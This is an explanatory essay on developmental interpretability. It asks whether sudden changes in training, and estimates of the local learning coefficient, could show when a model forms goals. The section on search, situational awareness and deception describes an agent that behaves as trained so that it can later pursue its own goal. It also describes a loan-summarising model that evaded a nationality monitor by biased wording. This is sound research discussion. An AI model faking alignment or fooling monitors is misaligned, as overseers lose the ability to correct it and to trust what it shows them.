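# Can Abrupt Changes During Training Show When AI Systems Form Goals?

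## What is the proposal, and what would count as goal formation?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Most research on neural networks' internals starts from a finished model, but researchers in this field compare copies saved during training and look for points at which the structure changes quickly. They hope the work will have practical as well as scientific value, because if a dangerous disposition forms at an identifiable moment, whoever runs the training might notice and stop. So far they know much more about the moments when models acquire skills than about the moments, if any, when models acquire goals.

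### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next.

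Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each of many thousands of steps, the computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss on a small batch of examples, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The parameters w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in each parameter and η is a small step size. Nobody writes the algorithm that the network ends up running, and researchers aren't automatically told when it changes. They can, however, save copies of the parameters at particular points in the run, called checkpoints, to test and take apart afterwards.

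Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of documents that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, for example by answering a question or moving through a maze. A reward scores the result, and updates to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is the more obvious place to look for goals because it scores a model on what its actions bring about, but a goal might form earlier, during pretraining.

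### An abrupt change: induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language-model training involves induction heads, which are small mechanisms for continuing patterns. Current language models use a network design called a transformer, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

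Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find a position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token, then copies the token at that position. Since this works on random tokens too, the model can't be relying on memorised common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much each model gains from having more earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the gain was under 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, both in tiny models and in one with 13 billion parameters.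 Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a bump. Most new abilities don't visibly change that curve because it averages over so many tokens.

The induction heads and the jump could share a hidden cause, so the team also intervened on the models. One-layer transformers lack the second layer that an induction head needs, and they never make the jump. When the team changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models made the jump and deeper models made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from context. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

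The change can look abrupt in the loss but gradual in individual parts of the model. In small transformers on a controlled task, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that the loss falls suddenly, almost to zero, as induction circuits form. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that many of the individual heads in those experiments strengthened gradually, and that their combined effect produced the sudden fall. Researchers have also made progress in explaining its timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved for a simplified transformer and task that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space. Three of those dimensions account for the induction head, and the time before it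 appears grows with the square of the context length.

### The 2023 proposal

Induction heads were one of two motivating examples in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), the LessWrong post that set out the research programme. The other came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and measured what share of a dimension each feature occupied during training. The shares jumped between a few fixed values, and the loss dropped suddenly at each jump. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. If so, induction heads would be an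 unusually visible case of something that happens throughout training.

Hoogland and colleagues call such changes phase transitions, though whether the term fits training is disputed. They give three reasons for organising research around them. Phase transitions occur in many kinds of networks. They should be easy to find, because measurable quantities change sharply when they happen. And they may be universal, much as different mice have the same organs in the same places. To detect them, the researchers propose using singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, and in particular a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient. They don't think everything in a network forms in sudden changes, but their working hypothesis is that enough does to justify this focus.

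The everyday aims are modest. They are to detect when structure changes, trace the change to some subset of the weights, and relate it to the network's other computations, so that researchers know when and where to apply other tools. The ideal is bolder, to "intervene to prevent the formation of misaligned values or dangerous capabilities", or else to abort the training run when such a transition appears. That sentence lists values and capabilities together, as though one method would work for both. A shorter statement of the agenda, *Developmental Interpretability*, mentions only the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders now describe the field in more purely scientific terms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as one of several attempts at a fundamental mechanics of learning.

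The commenter johnswentworth thought the post understated its case. Between sudden changes, the commenter argued, a model shifts slowly enough for observers to predict its behaviour and prepare. Such predictions fail at a sudden change, so safety work most needs to detect sudden changes, however much of the network's structure forms at other times. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that good test results at an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model if a capability can appear after a little more training.

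This is a strong reason to watch for sudden changes, but no reason to think that goals form during them. It also depends on slow changes being visible from outside, which they aren't always. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic can memorise their training examples early, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply, which is known as grokking. The general method grows gradually inside the network throughout the long period of failure, while behaviour barely changes. A misaligned goal could likewise form slowly and out of sight, especially if the model had some reason to behave well in the meantime. Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the post and admired the programme, also doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. Kosoy thought it more important to explain how networks generalise, with or without transitions.

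### Search, situational awareness and deception

Hoogland and colleagues list three tasks for which AI alignment plans often rely on interpretability: detecting planning in dangerous directions, checking whether a model can tell training from deployment, and detecting deception. Each task concerns something researchers had already tried to define.

*Learned search* is an internal process that considers possible actions or outcomes and selects among them by some criterion. In the standard account, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on the system's algorithm rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't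 an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, and it may produce a network that is one too, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The objective that such a network searches by, its mesa-objective, is whatever happened to work well in training. They concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals, so finding search might not mean finding a goal. Induction heads don't qualify as learned search, and Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers in their models.

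*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is being trained, tested or used. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) requires that the model know in technical detail how people develop models like it, be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and know that these facts are about itself. The paper illustrates the last requirement with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine but does nothing about it because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. This definition doesn't involve consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as knowledge that a model can use and that testers can check by its behaviour. It could come from pretraining, where the documents include papers and code about language models, or from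 later fine-tuning, where trainers reward accurate statements that a model makes about itself. *AI Awareness* (2025) divides it further, treating a model's ability to recognise whether it is in training, evaluation or deployment as separate from its ability to act on that knowledge.

A *deceptive disposition* is a tendency to appear to share the trainer's aims while pursuing others. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. The agent runs five times, and its trainers update it only after the first two runs. They want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. If it heads for B straight away, the update turns it into an A-seeker, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, its goal survives, and it can then reach B three times. For this strategy to work, the agent needs a goal that extends past the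 next update, some grasp of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A model might acquire these components of a deceptive disposition at quite different times, and the last could be a single piece of knowledge that requires no new mechanism.

Deceptive-looking behaviour can also be much simpler than this. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may have learned a reflex, which Smith and colleagues think is more likely because the task was so narrow. They argue that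 calling the behaviour strategic requires claims about what the model believes and wants.

### Why a goal is harder to test for than a capability

Olsson and colleagues could compute their score at any checkpoint without first deciding what the model's goal was, but no comparable score exists for goals. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. To tell them apart, a tester needs blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, and so must already have thought of redness as a possible goal. If the agent then skilfully pursues the red objects, researchers call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

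Both passes and failures on such tests are hard to interpret. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or pass because good behaviour serves some other goal. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a target square, and in some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Where two equally short routes led to the target, it picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. The model may want keys, or it may only have a habit learned from a great deal of text in which keys turn out to matter. We can't tell which from its moves alone.

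Probing a network's internal states for goals requires knowing what to look for, and it assumes that goals correspond to distinct states. Behavioural tests rely on assumptions in their definitions of "goal" and "agent". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both approaches.

A usable standard for goal formation has to compare checkpoints. If the maze agent goes to doors of any colour at one checkpoint, and at a later one goes to red objects while navigating just as well, then it has changed what it pursues, as far as its behaviour can show. The case would be much stronger if researchers also found the structure that selects the agent's target and could redirect the agent by altering it. A new skill alone, however sudden or alarming, would not meet this standard.

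### Four claims

To catch a goal as it forms and do something about it, four things have to be true.

1. The change is abrupt.
2. The measure registers it.
3. Someone can tell what changed.
4. There is time to act.

They can fail separately, and Hoogland and colleagues anticipated several ways this could happen. Large structures such as induction heads might form suddenly while nearly everything else develops gradually, with no sudden change to mark it. Sudden changes might be so frequent that nobody can tell which ones are important. A change might also involve so much of the network that interpreting it means interpreting the whole model again. Hoogland and colleagues respond to this last worry by citing experiments in which networks learned well while confined to a very small subspace of their parameters.

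Induction heads support the first three claims well, though partly through luck. The jump is sharp in the overall measures and big enough to show in the loss curve. Researchers could identify what had changed because they had already worked out the mechanism in two-layer models and had a test for it. They would not have such a test ready for a goal they hadn't thought of.

In 2023, another commenter asked whether one could see a transition coming. Daniel Murfet, an author of the post, replied that training and test performance lag behind these transitions, and that the learning coefficient had seemed to move earlier in toy models. Murfet did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. The spacing of checkpoints also limits how early one can detect a transition. For their larger models, Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint each time the number of training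 steps doubled. One fell at about 2.1 billion tokens, just before induction heads begin to form. By the next, at about 4.3 billion in most of those models, most of the window had passed.

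## What does the learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The learning coefficient measures how freely a network's parameters can vary before its loss rises. It is low when large changes to many of the parameters barely affect the loss, and high when small changes in most directions raise it. The definition is exact, but for almost every real network researchers can only estimate the coefficient by random sampling, and the estimate depends on choices that the definition doesn't specify.

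### Degeneracy

A network is degenerate at a given parameter setting if many nearby settings compute the same function. Some degeneracy exists at every setting. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

Other freedom exists only at particular settings of the weights. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives several examples. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. If no input in the data ever activates a unit, its outgoing weights are free, though different data might constrain them.

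This local freedom matters to developmental interpretability because training can remove it. When a network starts to use an idle unit, that unit's incoming weights begin to affect the network's output, so fewer of the nearby weight settings still work. A measure of degeneracy might therefore detect new structure whatever its function, but it doesn't indicate what that function is.

### The definition

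Suppose that w* is a local minimum of the loss L, so that no small change to the parameters makes L lower. (L here is the expected loss over everything the data source might produce, rather than the loss on one finite sample.) Draw a small ball around w* in the space of parameters, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within ε of L(w*). As the threshold ε tightens towards zero, the volume shrinks according to the law

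V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the simplest cases. Watanabe discovered this law for the whole parameter space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve an already small error.

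If a model has one parameter u and its loss is u², the loss is below ε when u lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If there are d parameters and the loss is the sum of their squares, the low-loss region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. The same is true of every model that statisticians call regular, meaning that every parameter setting gives a different distribution and the loss curves upwards in every direction.

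With two parameters u and v, the loss might be (u+v)², for example when two units have identical incoming weights and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. The loss is below ε in a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, but its length depends only on the size of the ball, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters. Raising u while lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so this direction adds nothing to λ.

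A direction with quartic loss, u⁴, falls between the quadratic and free cases. Its low-loss stretch extends to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the low-loss stretch shrinks to a quarter of its length for u² and to half for u⁴, but doesn't shrink in a free direction.

| Loss near the minimum | Size of the low-loss region | λ | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
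| u² + v² | ε | 1 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| u² + v⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 0 |
| no dependence on u | constant | 0 | 0 |

As the table shows, the contributions of separate parameters add up when the loss is a sum, but not when it is a product. For u²v², the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, which produces the logarithm and a multiplicity of 2.

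The table's last column concerns the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is the usual way to describe the shape of a minimum. Its rank is the number of directions in which the loss curves. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rank can't distinguish a quartic direction from a completely free one, because both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum. Average curvature can't always distinguish minima with different λ either. With two parameters, it is the same for the losses u² + v² and 2u², but λ is 1 for u² + v² and 1/2 for 2u², which leaves v free.

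Curvature also changes when someone rescales a ReLU network's weights without changing what the network computes, but λ stays the same. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which alters c but not the exponent.

λ measures the complexity of a function relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1, and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). Here f₁ returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table, which takes far longer to describe. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the loss rises only as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where the model returns its input, the loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is the simpler function. Lau and colleagues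 admit that the example feels contrived and think λ may behave more sensibly in neural networks. Still, a rise in λ doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a more sophisticated procedure.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that relies on a consequence of degeneracy, which is that wandering at random around w* won't raise the loss much if many nearby settings have low loss.

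1. Compute the checkpoint's loss, L_n(w*), on n examples.
2. Starting from w*, change all the parameters slightly, many thousands of times. Each change combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards w* and some random noise.
3. Discard the early part of this path, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the rest of the path, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by nβ, where β is a number that the user chooses.

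In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − L_n(w*)).

In the long run, the path should visit each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

This distribution is called the localized tempered posterior. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior gives the probability of each parameter setting given the data. A β below 1 tempers the posterior by giving the data less weight, and the term with γ localizes it by making distant settings improbable.

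The sampling method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, w changes by

(δ/2)[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where L_B is the loss on a small random batch of examples, δ is the step size, and the noise has variance δ in each parameter. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, which makes the method affordable for large networks.

We can see why the formula gives λ by ignoring the pull and writing t for nβ. For the loss u², the distribution exp(−tu²) is a bell curve whose variance, 1/(2t), is the average loss. Multiplying by t gives 1/2. For u⁴, the average loss is 1/(4t), which gives 1/4. More generally, if V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the settings whose loss is close to ε have a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting these by exp(−tε) gives an average loss of λ/t, and multiplying by t gives λ.

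### What the settings do

The standard choice for β, 1/log n, comes from the free energy formula, which links λ to Bayesian model selection. Watanabe proved that with this choice, and under some technical conditions, the estimate is right on average as n grows without limit. With a larger β, the estimate relies on smaller rises in loss, closer to the minimum. Even the standard β gives small rises. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a network with a λ of 1,000 would show an average rise of only about 0.014. An error of 0.001 in the checkpoint's loss would shift the estimate of λ by 72.

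The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampling path is pulled toward the checkpoint. If γ is too small, the path can drift into a region of lower loss, and the estimate may turn negative. If γ is too large, the samples reflect the pull more than the loss. Watanabe's proof assumes a neighbourhood with a sharp boundary, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that replacing the boundary with a soft pull gives the same answer for suitable values of γ.

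In their experience, the step size matters most. If the steps are too small, the path may not spread out before sampling ends, making the estimate too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or crash the sampler.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) measured the effect of these choices on the two-parameter loss u²v², taking the true minimum loss as the baseline. The exact λ is 1/2, but at the experiment's temperature a perfect sampler would give about 0.43. The estimate was about 0.39 with weak localization and 1.7 with very strong localization. Changing only the step size moved the estimate between 0.3 and 3.3.

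Settings that suit one network may not suit another. Lau and colleagues used steps 25 times smaller for their largest test networks than for their smallest. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a γ about eight times larger for a full model than for a single attention head.

### Checkpoints are not minima

The definition of λ requires a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually still on a slope. Cai calculated the estimate for a loss that is linear near the checkpoint, with gradient g. The sampling path moves downhill until the pull toward the checkpoint balances the slope, and the standard formula gives −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This estimate is negative and depends on the steepness of the slope and the user's choice of γ.

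This effect can dominate the estimate in practice. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and applied the standard estimator after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The average estimate was −3,161 after the first epoch, turned positive between the eighth and ninth, and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. Much of the early climb probably comes from the slope levelling off, though someone who plotted the curve might mistake it for growing complexity.

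The estimate also depends on the baseline. When Cai used the same samples but subtracted the lowest loss along the sampled path instead of the checkpoint's own loss, the estimate fell throughout, from 235 to 117 to 91. Cai proposes an alternative estimate based on the variance of the sampled loss, which needs no baseline, but a slope in the loss inflates that estimate too.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that λ is defined only at minima and that they apply the estimator elsewhere. They report stable estimates as long as the localization is strong enough. This stability eases concerns about noise, but an estimate that mostly reflects the slope and the pull could be stable too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the estimator to agents, also notes that reading the estimate as the true λ makes sense near a local minimum.

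Some evidence suggests that the estimator is informative away from minima. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used it on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. When training starts from very small weights, such a network lingers near one saddle point after another, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. The product of the network's matrices has a higher rank at each new saddle point. A modified version of the estimate rose with each move, as it should, but the ordinary loss curve shows these moves just as clearly.

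### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are also the main test case for the estimates, because for most other networks nobody knows the true λ. A deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix could, but many different sets of matrices multiply to the same result, so its parameter space is highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks.

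Lau and colleagues reported 545 tests on random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across this range, both at settings the researchers had constructed to be optimal and at minima found by ordinary training. The researchers plotted the errors but gave no overall figure, and they tuned the sampler separately for each size class.

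They also compared SGLD with an older method that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using small batches had little effect on the estimates there, but it can't show that either method found the true value.

The test on deep linear networks was weak because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all optimal settings, while Lau and colleagues measured λ at one optimal setting chosen at random, where the true value could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by building networks whose exact local λ they could calculate. They tried plain SGLD and four other samplers on 100 problems per configuration, taking 50,000 steps for each estimate and keeping the last 10%.

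In networks of up to 100 million parameters, plain SGLD's estimates at the most degenerate optimal settings were accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs failed. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared these settings with more typical optimal ones, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate settings and about right at typical ones. The adaptive variants gave systematically high estimates at typical settings, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The error therefore depends on how degenerate the network is, which is what the user wants to find out.

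Theory also doesn't explain why the samplers work as well as they do. The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the loss doesn't steepen too quickly far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. These networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy, because their λ always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal settings. In the quartic case, λ is smaller than that. Success on deep linear networks is therefore good evidence that the estimator can work at scale, but weaker evidence that it works in a language model.

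### Reliable ordering, unreliable values

Because of these errors, researchers mostly compare estimates with one another and rely little on any single value. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier whose true λ they couldn't know. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on test images. The training loss had reached zero in most of the runs, so they couldn't have used it to tell those runs apart.

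Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates correctly ranked two networks by learning coefficient, using every pair in a size class. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers did better than the others over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks well at step sizes too small to give accurate values, so a sampler may be useful for comparing networks even when its estimates are inaccurate.

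Suppose two checkpoints of the same network are measured with the same data and sampler settings. If the estimates differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, there are some grounds for saying which checkpoint is more complex, but not by how much. Neither estimate can be compared with one from a study that used other settings. For example, Cai repeated the measurements on digit networks with four localization strengths. The standard estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 in all 20 combinations of network and strength, but the average rise was 48 with the strongest localization and 417 with the weakest.

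Even the ordering isn't guaranteed, since over those same epochs the estimate fell when Cai used the lowest loss on the path as the baseline. Hitchcock and Hoogland's ranking test compared separate networks at exact minima, which is easier than ranking successive checkpoints of one network on a slope. A careful user would therefore repeat the estimates with several values of γ and several step sizes, and trust only the features that persist. The choice of sampler can also make errors easier to notice. When Hitchcock and Hoogland used overly large steps on a small language model, RMSProp-SGLD failed obviously, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

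Even if the estimates ranked every pair of checkpoints correctly, distortion could also mislead anyone looking for abrupt changes. It could make a steady climb look like a sudden step, or a step look like a steady climb. The curve's peaks and troughs would remain, but the steepness of a rise might change.

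## Are abrupt changes in training phase transitions in the theory's sense?

Singular learning theory predicts phase transitions as the amount of data grows: when a dataset passes a certain size, the Bayesian posterior can shift suddenly from one region of parameter space to another. Researchers also use the term for a rapid move between plateaus in a single training run. The most direct evidence that the two kinds of transition are connected comes from one very small network.

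### The free energy formula

Take a region of parameter space whose lowest loss is L, and suppose there are n training examples. The posterior gives a setting with loss L + ε a weight proportional to exp(−n(L + ε)). The volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss is proportional to ε^λ, so the region's total weight is proportional to exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). The region's free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of this total:

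F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

The constant c collects terms that barely change with n, including the effect of the prior (the probabilities assigned to the settings before any data). The region with the lowest F holds most of the posterior.

With little data, a simple region can win despite its higher loss. As n grows, nL outgrows λ log n, and lower loss eventually matters more. Suppose region B has a loss lower than region A's by δL and a learning coefficient higher by δλ. If their constants are equal, they have equal free energy at the critical sample size n*, where

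n*/log n* = δλ/δL.

If δλ is 10 and δL is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. The change is quick but not instantaneous, with the odds shifting from about ten to one in favour of A at 8,860 examples to about ten to one in favour of B at 9,380. If δL were 0.001 instead, n* would be about 117,000. If B had both the lower loss and the lower λ, it would be ahead from the start and there would be no transition, unless the constants produced one.

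None of these quantities is a number of training steps. In a run that reuses a fixed dataset, n never changes. Pretraining is closer to the theory, because a language model sees most of its text only once, so n increases with the number of steps. But a run is at one parameter setting at a time and moves only a short distance at each step, whereas the posterior covers the whole space, so its weight can shift from A to B even if a region of high loss separates them.

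### A network with both kinds of transition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of transition in a version of the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used. The network must reproduce six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units, and only one input is non-zero in each example. Its weights represent each input as an arrow in the plane, and each output has an adjustable constant called a bias.

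The team proved that several regular polygons of arrows are critical points, which are parameter settings where the loss has no slope. In the pentagon, five inputs have arrows and the network ignores the sixth, though in one variant it outputs the ignored input's average value. In the hexagon, all six inputs have arrows. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three parameters that were free, the new arrow's two coordinates and its bias, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

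The table gives their exact values for λ and the loss, with free energies calculated from those values and their estimates of the constants.

| Arrangement | λ | Loss | F at 400 examples | F at 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 | 73.1 | 120.7 |
| Pentagon with a guess | 8.5 | 0.0618 | 79.3 | 124.1 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 | 76.6 | 113.3 |

The simple formula predicts the shift from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Including the constants raises the prediction to 601, because the hexagon has longer arrows and the prior gives more probability to small weights. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, using ten random datasets at each size, and sorted the samples by shape. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is a success for a formula that is strictly valid only as the number of examples grows without limit.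 The team warns against reading much into any agreement below about 400 examples.

They also trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a square arrangement, to make transitions easier to see, and another 400 started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The loss plateaued at levels that matched those of the known critical points. When it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated λ rose. The estimates were negative at the most degenerate arrangements, so only their order is informative there.

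No run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the only shift the team had confirmed in the posterior, even though the formula favours the hexagon by more than a thousand to one at 1,000 examples. Gradient descent did sometimes move from the plain pentagon to the version with a guess, which was nearby and had lower loss, although the formula favours the plain pentagon by about thirty to one at that sample size.

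### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Under Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, if training moves from region A to region B, the posterior also shifts from A to B at some sample size. The reverse need not hold, so the hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur in training, such as the one from pentagon to hexagon.

This link is weaker than it may sound, because the sample size needn't be the one used in training and neither region has to hold much of the posterior. For instance, by the formula, the pentagon with a guess overtakes the plain pentagon at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon already has nearly all the probability. We therefore can't use the hypothesis to predict when a run will make a transition, or whether it will make one at all.

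The team saw eight kinds of transition in training and concluded that six probably had antecedents. The other two were inconclusive because the predicted sample sizes were so small that slight errors in λ or the constants would change the answer. For one of the six, the predicted sample size was about 380, where the team didn't fully trust the formula.

The hypothesis rules out a training run moving to a region with both lower loss and lower λ, because at large n such a move has no antecedent.

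### True transition or S-shaped curve?

When Timaeus, a research organisation founded to pursue developmental interpretability, launched in 2023, it considered the strongest criticism of the programme to be that, although phase transitions exist in neural network training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment work. A commenter on the launch announcement also questioned whether they exist, asking if anyone had shown one in a network that wasn't a toy. Many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, but a phase transition in physics requires a different state to become the one that minimises an energy. The commenter doubted that induction heads met that standard and suspected the simpler explanation that several components had to develop together.

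To see how this simpler cause works, suppose the strength of a mechanism is the product of two parameters, a and b, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The slope of the loss with respect to each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so if both start near zero, neither moves much at first. If both start at 0.001, and we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, ab takes about 5.8 units to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If both start at a millionth, ab takes 12.7 units to reach 0.1, but still only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The loss therefore plateaus and then drops sharply, though the calculation involves no posterior or amount of data. Induction is a natural candidate for this explanation because it needs two attention heads working together.

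Murfet, a co-author of the toy-model paper, replied that the commenter was asking about two different things. The first, a shift in the posterior, is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. In the second, one critical point strongly influences the training run for a while, and then another does. In larger networks, this second kind of change might happen without a clear plateau. Murfet said that to argue that a Bayesian transition lies behind such a change, researchers mainly need to show that λ, which they can estimate, is higher at the later critical point. Murfet accepted that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

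This test is too easy to pass. Training lowers the loss, and networks often become more complex as they learn, so many ordinary improvements would qualify. The estimated λ can also rise just because the slope under the checkpoint is levelling off, as it did in Cai's digit networks. A drop in loss with a rise in estimated λ is compatible with the hypothesis, but we would also expect it if two components had grown together.

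### Saddle points

Researchers who study training dynamics have an explanation of plateaus that predates the Bayesian one. A training run slows down near a saddle point, drifts onto a direction in which the loss falls, and then speeds up. In the calculation above, the point where a and b are both zero is a saddle. Deep linear networks pass one saddle after another and learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Chen and colleagues cite this work and hope that singular learning theory can give it a more general foundation.

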